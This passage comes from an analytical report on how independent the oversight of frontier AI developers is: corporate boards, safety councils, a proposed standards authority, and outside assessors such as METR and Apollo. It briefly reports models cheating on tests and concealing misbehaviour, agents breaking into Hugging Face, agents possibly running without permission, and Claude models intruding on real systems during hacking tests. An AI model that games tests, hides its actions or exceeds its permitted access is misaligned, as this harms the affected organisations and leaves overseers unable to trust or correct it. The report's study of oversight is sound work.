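The critics' other main complaint is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard from October 2026, found that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors were not also directors of the company. Those two, Kolter and new member Paul Christiano, both serve on the committee. Any other member of the committee also helps to run the company that the committee oversees.

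In July 2026, David Vélez, who runs Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs BNY, joined both of OpenAI's boards. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* connects their appointment with OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public. Not For Private Gain noted that both banks are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature them on its website. A bank that is a customer has mixed interests, because it wants better tools soon but would suffer badly if an AI agent broke into its systems.

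D'Angelo, whom OpenAI chose for its safety committee, has a conflict of interest. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, he holds shares in Cerebras, a chip maker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the 2025 agreements. Halting an important model could reduce OpenAI's need for chips. Nobody has shown that this conflict affected his judgment.

The Foundation's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them, so a group made up mostly of company directors decides who oversees the company. Board members who want to use these powers also face a discouraging precedent. In November 2023 an earlier nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Altman, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

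#### What OpenAI has done since

The agreements gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026 met that condition about six weeks early. The company also promised to publish a report on its mission at least once a year. The first was due around late October 2026 and had not appeared when Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September.

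The OpenAI Foundation argues that Christiano strengthens its oversight because he has been an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI Report Card* replies that the appointment looks like public relations, given its timing after the Hugging Face break-in. Both could be true, since a company under pressure may appoint a serious critic for appearances and he may still criticize it.

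California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who negotiated one of the agreements, has since sued OpenAI. His lawsuit of 16 November alleges that the company used a flawed environment, "without proper oversight", to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls. If Bonta is right, the committee either didn't know about the danger or failed to stop the tests, and the public has no way to tell which.

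### Anthropic's trust and Google DeepMind's councils

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent of the company and has less direct power. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. They have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. The trust appointed Jay Kreps, a software executive, to the board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, in 2025.

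Anthropic's trust is strong on ties and appointments, where OpenAI's committee is weak. But it can't order the company to hold back a model and would have to act through the directors it elects, which is slow if a release is a few days away. Large enough shareholder majorities can also change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

Technical knowledge is another weak point. Christiano was one of the first five trustees but left in 2024 for a government post. Those who remained or joined over the next year came mainly from charities, global health and national security. They may be good judges of character and public policy, but they would have struggled to notice, for example, that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had overlooked the contractors' platforms.

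Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relies on its own employees for its safety councils. In 2025 it described a Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by two senior managers, that reviewed projects against the company's principles. An AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, dealt with extreme risks from very capable systems. Legg was writing about those risks before DeepMind existed, and people at his level can see almost anything they ask for.

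Google DeepMind's councils probably have better knowledge and information than either of the others, but they also have the closest ties to the company, because every member works for it. Under the safety framework Google published in 2025, these councils are supposed to review plans when a model approaches a dangerous level of ability, but the framework doesn't describe how they could overrule the company's executives. This makes them closer to a management review than to a safety committee. Such a review can prevent many mistakes, but it gives outsiders little additional reason to believe the result.

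### Advisory councils

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025, a few weeks after the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. The eight members were mostly psychologists, psychiatrists and researchers who study how technology affects mental health, particularly in young people. OpenAI said it would remain responsible for its own decisions.

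Critics quickly noticed that the council had no specialist in suicide prevention, the subject of the lawsuit. It did include Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech, who had studied signs of suicidal thinking in people's online posts, and OpenAI also consulted a separate network of doctors that included psychiatrists. But someone who can detect a risk in data may not know what to say to a person in danger, and ChatGPT has to respond to such people.

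On the day OpenAI announced the council, Altman said that ChatGPT would let adults have erotic conversations. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the council's members had unanimously opposed the idea at a January meeting, partly because they feared that users would become emotionally dependent. OpenAI at first kept preparing the feature, but later in March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely.

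OpenAI eventually did what its council wanted, but this is only weak evidence that it listened, because employees and investors had also objected and the company was trying to concentrate on its main products. The public knows about the disagreement only because someone described a private meeting to a newspaper. Otherwise, readers would have seen eight respected people listed on a web page and might have assumed that they approved.

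#### Google's ethics council of 2019

Google announced an ethics council, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, on 26 March 2019. It had eight members, including a philosopher, several computer scientists and a former US diplomat, and was to meet four times that year.

Google wanted a range of political views on its AI advisory council, and its appointees included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her, citing her statements about transgender people and immigrants, the groups they feared would suffer most from badly designed AI. Some also objected to another member, the head of a drone company. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew from the council. Google dissolved it on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

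The employees were asking whose interests the council would defend, and hardly anyone had argued about whether its members understood AI. Google had no good answer, because it had picked the members itself and given them no defined powers. A council with a clear task might have survived the same argument, since people put up with colleagues they dislike more readily when they have something to decide.

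#### The resignations at Axon

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for police, had a more successful ethics board for a while. It set the board up in 2018 with academics, civil-liberties advocates and people with police experience. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed.

In 2022 Axon asked its AI ethics board about a limited trial of drones carrying Tasers, for use by police. After long discussion the board voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, then announced plans to put Taser drones in schools, although board members had urged him not to. This was a much broader use than the one the board had just rejected.

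Nine of the 12 members resigned that June. Axon paused the project a day before they announced their resignations, so their threat to resign may have succeeded where the vote had failed, although they could use that threat only once.

Neither Axon's board nor Google's council could give orders, but Axon's board was more useful because it met, issued reports under its own name and had members willing to resign publicly. Outsiders could compare its advice with what Axon did. An AI developer could make the same comparison possible by letting its advisers publish their recommendations, with secrets removed, and then saying which ones it had rejected.

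### Expertise and distance

People who know enough to catch a mistake in advanced AI research have often worked for a developer, hope to, or have friends who do. People without such ties may miss the mistake. An example with invented numbers shows what each kind of committee member can add.

Suppose a release has ten serious problems, and an expert with close ties to the developer notices eight of them and raises six, while an outsider without ties notices four and raises them all. The expert is more useful in this case. The outsider would be more useful only if the expert's ties kept him quiet about more than half of the problems he noticed.

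If both sit on the committee and find problems independently, there is a 24% chance that neither raises a given problem (0.4 × 0.6), so together they would raise 7.6 of the ten on average. But if the outsider depends on the expert's briefings, he can raise only what the expert has already mentioned, and the total falls back to six. Independent members therefore add little to a committee unless they have their own staff and their own access to the evidence.

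Christiano's career shows how difficult it is to find qualified advisers without ties. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped to develop a standard method for training chatbots from people's feedback. He then founded a research nonprofit, where METR began as a project. He has been a trustee at Anthropic and an adviser at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body. Hardly anyone is better qualified to question OpenAI's researchers, but a reader could find ties between him and almost every organisation that might check his work.

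Christiano's ties don't seem to have made him complacent. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that no developer, including OpenAI, was on course to make the risk acceptable. He also said that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's practices by joining, and that people should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

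That is sensible advice about his own appointment. Having him there makes it more likely that someone will ask OpenAI awkward questions, which is a modest reason to expect better decisions. It doesn't make OpenAI's test results more accurate, and readers would be wrong to give the company's past reports more credit because of him. The food experiments suggest that the public may not do so anyway, since respected partners in those experiments never fully made up for a company's presence.

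Christiano kept his government post when he joined OpenAI's committee, but agreed to stay out of any government work involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. This was the right way to handle the conflict of interest, but it means the government can no longer use him for the work he knows best.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Developers can make a committee less dependent on a single company by sharing it. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with its rivals, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three companies hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, without government oversight.

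It would turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific standards, write rules for reporting incidents and certify outside auditors. The working group had not decided whether it should also test models itself. Some members thought that CAISI lacked the resources to do all the testing needed.

Most of what is known about the proposed safety body's leadership comes from anonymous sources. The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, to be chief executive, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). They had also contacted Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a longer summary on a Chinese financial news site, also lists former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg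 as under discussion for senior posts. Christiano and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, were possible scientific advisers. The companies had not yet contacted everyone under consideration.

Several of these people would have conflicts of interest. Krishnan used to be a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI (Business Standard, *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs*, 2026). If he kept a share in the firm's funds, he could profit from a company he was regulating. Christiano would help write standards for OpenAI while sitting on its board. Barnes would advise a body that decides which auditors qualify, and METR would presumably want to be one of them. Anyone who knew enough to do these jobs well would probably have similar ties, so the authority would need firm rules about when its leaders must step aside.

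The more serious doubts are about control. The companies modeled the new body on FINRA, which supervises brokers in the United States. FINRA is private, but brokers who deal with the public must by law belong to it, it can fine or expel them, and a government agency has to approve its rules. The three developers had first wanted government involvement too. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration, and that nobody had set out what enforcement powers the new body would have.

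Without the government's part, the authority would lack what gives FINRA much of its force. It could still do some good, because three competitors would have reason to watch one another, and a common rule on reporting incidents would make it easier to notice when one of them had failed to report one. But they would also share an interest in standards that all three could already meet, especially if smaller rivals would struggle to meet them. Some people in the industry fear that the standards would disadvantage developers of open models in this way. Meta, whose chief executive has rejected common standards, was not expected to be among the first companies assessed. The working group had not decided who would have to join, so a developer that disliked the rules might stay out.

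## What makes an outside assessor independent

The authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would certify outside auditors, so it would have to decide which are independent enough. Developers also rely on outside assessors to make their findings more credible. OpenAI, for example, wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it invites outside experts partly to build trust in its evaluations and safeguards.

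An assessor's independence depends on more than money, though people often treat it as a financial question. A developer can influence an assessor it has never paid, and an assessor can be independent in some ways while depending heavily on the developer in others.

### The parts of independence

An assessor that depends on developers' fees has a reason to please them. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, but those accountants keep a good deal of freedom because professional and legal rules govern what they must check and who can read their opinion. Developers' fees can likewise do less harm when someone other than the developer decides what the assessor checks and who reads the findings.

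A developer can also favour assessors whose methods suit it, as drug companies did with cardiologists. According to CNA, experts have raised this concern about Anthropic and OpenAI, which both choose their own reviewers.

Whoever chooses the question also limits what the assessor can find. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered the risk that AI might automate research. However good that review was, it could not have uncovered the missing filters on the contractors' platforms, because those concerned biological and chemical weapons.

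Access covers the model, the documents and the people. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that assessors who test a model for dangerous abilities often get limited access to it, limited information about it and little time, which can make their results less rigorous. Interviews can be as useful as documents, but they are less useful if a manager decides who may talk.

Developers can control publication through approval, which lets them review a report and block it, or through redaction, which lets them remove only particular information, such as trade secrets, from a report that is otherwise published. Redaction is much milder, but it can still remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Readers are better off if the assessor may at least say that something important is missing.

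Finally, an assessor's independence depends on who can end the arrangement. A developer that can dismiss its assessors at any time has some influence over the rest of their work, even if it never uses that power.

### AEF-1 and the assurance levels

Two groups have tried to turn these considerations into a standard. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of assessors that includes METR, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues instead grade audits by how much confidence their results deserve.

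Brundage and colleagues describe a scale of four assurance levels. At level 1, auditors work for a limited time and depend heavily on what the company gives them. At level 4, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The group proposes level 1 as the baseline for developers of advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

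An assessment could satisfy AEF-1 and still deserve only modest confidence, for instance if a fully independent assessor had only two weeks and a few documents. A team with months of deep access could learn far more but fail AEF-1's minimum conditions because the developer could block its report. Readers therefore need to know both how independent the assessor was and how much it checked.

In September 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let assessors work inside their offices, the Forum published a longer list of conditions for this arrangement. The embedded assessors would have the same access to systems, data, tools and spaces as the developer's own assessors. They would also be able to reach the board, publish their results and work without fear of retaliation. Each developer would admit several assessors with different specialities. Dozens of people signed the list, including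 the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell (*OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, The News International, 2026).

The Forum's members were writing the terms of their own future work, and one of them is an institute founded by Brundage, a former OpenAI employee. They have an interest in getting more access, which readers mostly share, since an assessor that sees more can report more. But they have less reason to write strict rules about their own staff, funders and friendships.

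### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR began its June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a note on its own independence. METR had seen sensitive information under a non-disclosure agreement, so OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before publication.

METR and OpenAI informally agreed that OpenAI's reviewers would look for confidential material and would not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. It was also free to publish anything that depended only on public information. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to mistake the evaluation for "robust formal oversight".

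A legal team has good reason to check a report for trade secrets. It is harder to see why communications staff, who look after the company's reputation, should also have to approve it.

OpenAI did let METR publish some unwelcome findings. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up, and that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour. This is fair evidence that the informal understanding held in June. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if METR found something that threatened a release, because OpenAI would then have much more to lose by keeping to an unwritten agreement.

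The terms mattered more than usual because the measurements depended so much on METR's judgment. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

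It still concluded, based partly on the general trend in AI and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model could not fully automate AI research. If OpenAI had kept those scores private, it could have blocked this kind of conclusion.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had already obtained better terms for a larger project, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which it published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which confidential facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four.

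None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor corrections in response to their comments. Its conclusion did not flatter the companies' security. METR found that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start running without permission on a small scale, but could not yet make such an operation hard to shut down.

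However, each company could leave the project without public explanation at any time before it approved the use of its confidential information. This could skew the published results. Suppose ten developers take part, four have a serious weakness, and two of those four leave quietly. The published report would cover eight developers and find the weakness in two of them. Readers would think that a quarter of developers had the problem, when the true share was 40%.

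Such a report could mislead readers through the companies it omits, even if everything in it is correct. METR named four companies, and a reader can't tell whether a fifth began the process and withdrew.

The companies could also redact or anonymise confidential facts about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without notice.

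METR was frank about how much it had wanted to stay on good terms with the companies. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment.

Most careful writers would cut a claim like that. It is unclear whether METR would have been equally strict with a weak claim that flattered a company. If it was stricter with unflattering claims, the report would slightly favour the companies, even though each decision seemed reasonable by itself. The lack of comparisons also makes the report less useful to a customer or an insurer choosing between developers, who would want to know which was safer.

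METR stands by its conclusions and has said that future assessments need clearer rules about disclosure. Its openness is a reason to give the report more weight, because readers can now take into account the silent exit and the redactions, which few would have guessed at.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

When METR reviews a risk report, it examines whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that two Claude models posed little risk of contributing to a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions, but thought Anthropic was overconfident about some of the supporting arguments.

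METR showed its criticisms to Anthropic before publishing them. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three significant and nine minor. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were removed, many of them because Anthropic had improved its report.

Correcting mistakes before publication improves the document, but it also hides how good the developer's work was before someone checked it. A reader who judged Anthropic's own standards by the final review would see about half the faults METR had found.

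Anthropic also let METR read the passages it planned to remove from the public version, and asked it to comment on them publicly. METR thought the cuts were small and that publishing the missing details would mainly have helped competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models. But it wanted readers to know more about one cut, about how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between two models. Anthropic then said in the public report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power behind the newer model.

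This is a sensible way to handle secrets. The public learns that the figure exists and that someone outside the company has considered it, without learning the figure itself. But readers have to trust METR's judgment about material they will never see.

METR was much more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, and had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used them. METR had several objections:

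- Anthropic had surveyed too few people and offered them answers that were too coarse. Earlier research by METR had also found that people answer such surveys inaccurately.
- The argument overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.
- Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Based on Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the low rating. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including the results of its own tests.

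The outside assessor agreed that the risk was very low but found the report inadequate. A press officer could truthfully mention only the first finding, and a critic only the second, but a reader needs both to understand how much the report is worth.

METR published two versions of this review. In the original, METR assessed the report as Anthropic first sent it, and in the updated version it took into account the revisions it expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends the original. Publishing both avoids the weakness of the 2025 review, because readers can see what was wrong with the report before Anthropic could correct it.

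### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in put outsiders under the most pressure. Wijk and colleagues (two METR employees and one from Redwood Research) were scheduled to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July 2026. OpenAI invited them back twice in August because they had pointed out gaps in the data, for a total of six days.

The report would have been considerably worse if OpenAI had kept to the original two days. At first the investigators had about 285 records of what individual agents had done, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300, chosen by a broader search. They learned only on the third visit that a word they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was the name of an agent.

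The three assessors took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000. They could hardly have managed without it, because many of the records were far too long for them to read and they gave most of the analysis to AI agents. They warned readers that the agents' judgment was much worse than that of human researchers and that the agents' work was difficult to check.

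The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for this analysis, and some of the agents they were investigating ran on the same model. Nobody has shown that this affected the findings, but an assessor with the time and permission to repeat a sample of the work with another company's model could have removed the doubt.

OpenAI had more control over the questions. It set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. Six resembled questions METR had published before, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The questions covered what the agents had done and why. The scope excluded the warning signs from May, the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its plans for what to do next.

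The investigators could not run the research model that had carried out most of the attack or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data. OpenAI supplied a great deal of it, and nine of its researchers answered the investigators' questions at some length.

OpenAI could redact any confidential information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 of these word for word, and they paraphrased others. They stated at the top of the public report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in the places they had marked.

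They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in places after hearing from OpenAI. They said they were aware of a difficult incentive not to embarrass OpenAI too much, because other developers might then never let outsiders investigate an incident. They stand by their answers to the seven questions.

The report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it is not evidence that OpenAI handled the incident well, because the investigators had agreed not to examine that. OpenAI supplied the records and could have left some out, so the report falls far short, on the scale Brundage and colleagues use, of an audit that would work against a dishonest company. The investigators did check a random sample of the agents' messages against the records, which gave them some protection against accidental gaps.

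### The schemes of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers let outside assessors work inside their companies with the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. The negotiations that followed were difficult. Reuters reported, in an article carried by CNA, that both companies wanted considerable control over what the assessors could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

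Anthropic announced its scheme on 15 October and OpenAI followed on 16 November. The table sets out the main terms.

| Scheme | Assessor | Task and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | A narrow investigation, at present of the risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, middle tier | — | More information than the lowest tier | No approval; Anthropic can redact, and the assessor can object publicly |
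| Anthropic, highest tier | METR, with six staff | Office space, company laptops and about the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors | As for the middle tier |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, with six staff for four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether anyone would notice | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
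| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in one very large training run; a second assessment depends on further agreement | Findings after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| OpenAI | Transluce, for six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

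Anthropic gave METR the most freedom of any assessor in the table. METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up the right to veto them. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

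Some things are still off limits, including customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Excluding architecture could matter because the designs that Greenblatt and Balesni opposed in the summer would have made models harder to monitor. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, but it can't do this for material it was never shown.

Anthropic compared its arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer.

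Krell is right that six people will have to leave most of the company's work unread. But the comparison with bank examiners has a bigger flaw, which is that Anthropic chose METR and could choose someone else next year. Bank examiners work for the government, so a bank can't replace them if it dislikes their conclusions.

### Employee-like access at OpenAI

By the end of September, OpenAI had already softened Altman's promise of "employee-like" access. Its new principles called for clearly agreed requests and proportionate access within legal, security and intellectual-property limits, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*. Balesni recalls that assessors were still bargaining with OpenAI for small improvements in access the week he left the company. He asked his colleagues why they were having those conversations at all, given Altman's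 promise.

Critics raised several objections to the November terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow tasks, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* also reports that OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees Apollo can interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance.

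Mother Jones, a magazine whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI could also approve each member of an assessor's team in many cases. On thezvi, Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but noted that none of the four assessors would check whether OpenAI followed its own safety rules. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

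Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Depending on the task, they may see source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. OpenAI said that no standards yet existed for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

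This is a reasonable defence of starting carefully, but the access still falls short of what Altman promised. Someone who can talk only to approved colleagues and can't read the company's messages does not have an employee's access in any ordinary sense. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. He was right about the terms but may have been wrong about OpenAI's intentions, since its commercial and legal staff could have raised problems that Altman had not considered.

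The critics had less reason to complain about publication. In June, OpenAI could have blocked any of METR's conclusions that depended on confidential information. In November, it agreed not to remove a finding from Apollo's reports merely for being unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions or makes them harder to assess. These written terms are close to those Anthropic offered METR. OpenAI's scheme falls further behind Anthropic's in what assessors may investigate and whom they may ask.

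Apollo's conversations with employees are a more awkward case. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from having office gossip published, and a careful assessor would want to verify what people said anyway. But the arrangement works only if employees are willing to talk, and the October dismissals may have discouraged them.

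METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with their staff. Employees would probably be less candid about a manager's decisions if they knew that the manager would hear about the conversation. Private interviews carry some risk of leaks, but assessors have already signed confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI could still redact secrets from the report.

### Dependence without payment

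METR can afford to refuse developers' money. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, and in 2024 it announced support from the Audacious Project, which brings philanthropists together to fund large projects. The $400,000 worth of model use that METR and Redwood accepted from OpenAI would be less than 1% of the $71 million.

Developers also give METR access and free model use for its general research and engineering, beyond its assessments. METR would survive financially if they stopped, but it could not easily do its main work, because only OpenAI can give it access to an unreleased OpenAI model. An assessor that is well funded by donors can therefore still depend on developers for access to their models.

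The effects are visible in METR's own accounts of its decisions. METR avoided comparing companies in the Frontier Risk Report, and in the Hugging Face report it considered whether its wording would discourage other developers from inviting investigators. A reader commented on METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

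That was probably true in the spring of 2026, but less so in the autumn, when OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly promised to admit assessors and had a lot to lose by expelling one. A well-known assessor that resigned in protest would now attract more attention than most of its reports. The threat of resignation works only if the assessor is free to say that it has left and why, whereas METR offered companies a silent exit in its pilot.

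There is also some direct evidence that criticism need not end an assessor's relationship with a developer. In May, METR called Anthropic's February report inadequate, and in October Anthropic gave METR more access than it had given anyone else. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR less than three months after the Hugging Face report. But the public can't see the criticisms that METR considered and left out, so this evidence covers only the criticisms it published.

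Assessors and developers can also depend on the same funders. Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic, and the foundation through which he gives most of his money has been a major funder of AI safety research, including Redwood's. Such a donor could gain financially if an assessor reassured the public about Anthropic. That doesn't mean he wants assessors to do so, and people who fund research on the dangers of AI may prefer to hear about them. Readers can judge such ties only if assessors disclose their funders.

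METR's confidentiality policy covers, among other subjects, its relationships with developers and its funding (METR, 2026). The policy sorts information into six levels, from public to closely restricted even among METR's own staff. An assessor that handles several rivals' secrets needs such rules, but it may have agreed not to disclose details of a relationship that would help readers judge its report. OpenAI's protocols for its November programme, set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, include cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest.

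A shared outlook is harder to disclose. Many assessors of advanced AI, like the developers' safety staff, became interested in the subject because they feared that people might lose control of it. They are likely to look hard for signs of that danger and may pay less attention to others, such as the effects of chatbots on lonely teenagers. This outlook could easily produce too much alarm, and does not bias them towards reassurance.

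Using assessors with different perspectives, as the Forum requested, would help here. Anthropic has partly done this by bringing in SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and Faculty, a consulting business owned by Accenture. It was also in talks with Hugging Face.

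## How public statements about safety findings gain or lose belief

Most people learn about safety findings from announcements and news stories. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when people should believe statements they can't check. Much of their answer depends on how much the speaker would lose by saying the same thing if it were false.

### Costly and costless statements

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence argued that employers who can't observe ability directly pay more for graduates because a degree can reveal ability even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that able people find it easier to get one. To be persuasive, a signal must be harder or riskier for a dishonest speaker to send than for an honest one, and expense alone doesn't ensure this. A developer that invites outsiders to attack its safeguards, for example, risks much less if the safeguards are good.

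Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make without effort or penalty and that nobody can check. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that such statements can still carry some information if the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing.

In an invented example of their model, an AI model's danger is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and only the developer knows it. The public wants precautions that match the danger, while the developer wants them 10 points weaker. The public can't trust an exact figure, because the developer would gain by understating it. But it can believe the developer's choice between two words if "low" means a danger below 70 and "high" means one above 70. The public would then set precautions at the average danger for each range, which is 35 for "low" and 85 for "high".

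A developer whose model stood at exactly 70 would want precautions of 60, halfway between 35 and 85, so it would have no reason to prefer either word. Below 70 it does better by saying "low", and above 70 by saying "high", so it has no reason to lie. If it wanted precautions weaker by 25 points or more, the public would learn nothing even from these two words. A vague statement from a developer with a modest conflict of interest can therefore deserve more belief than a precise one.

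Real developers can sometimes be caught and punished for saying things they don't mean, so few of their statements are entirely without risk. The table sorts some common statements by what a developer would lose by making them insincerely.

| Statement | Cost to an insincere developer |
|---|---|
| A promise to be careful | Nothing at first, and later only if outsiders notice that it broke the promise and make it pay |
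| An admission of failure | Embarrassment and perhaps lawsuits, but little extra if the failure was about to come out anyway |
| A delayed release | Lost sales, unless the model wasn't ready or the developer lacked the computers to run it |
| A published test that others can repeat | Its reputation, once somebody repeats the test and gets a different result |

A repeatable test is the most convincing, because an honest developer gives up almost nothing by offering one. Promises vary more in how convincing they are. OpenAI gave up nothing when Sam Altman promised assessors employee-like access, but the promise was specific enough for critics to compare it with the eventual terms.

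### A conclusion stronger than the evidence

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking skills. In these tests, a model has to break into a made-up company's computers and find hidden text. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise.

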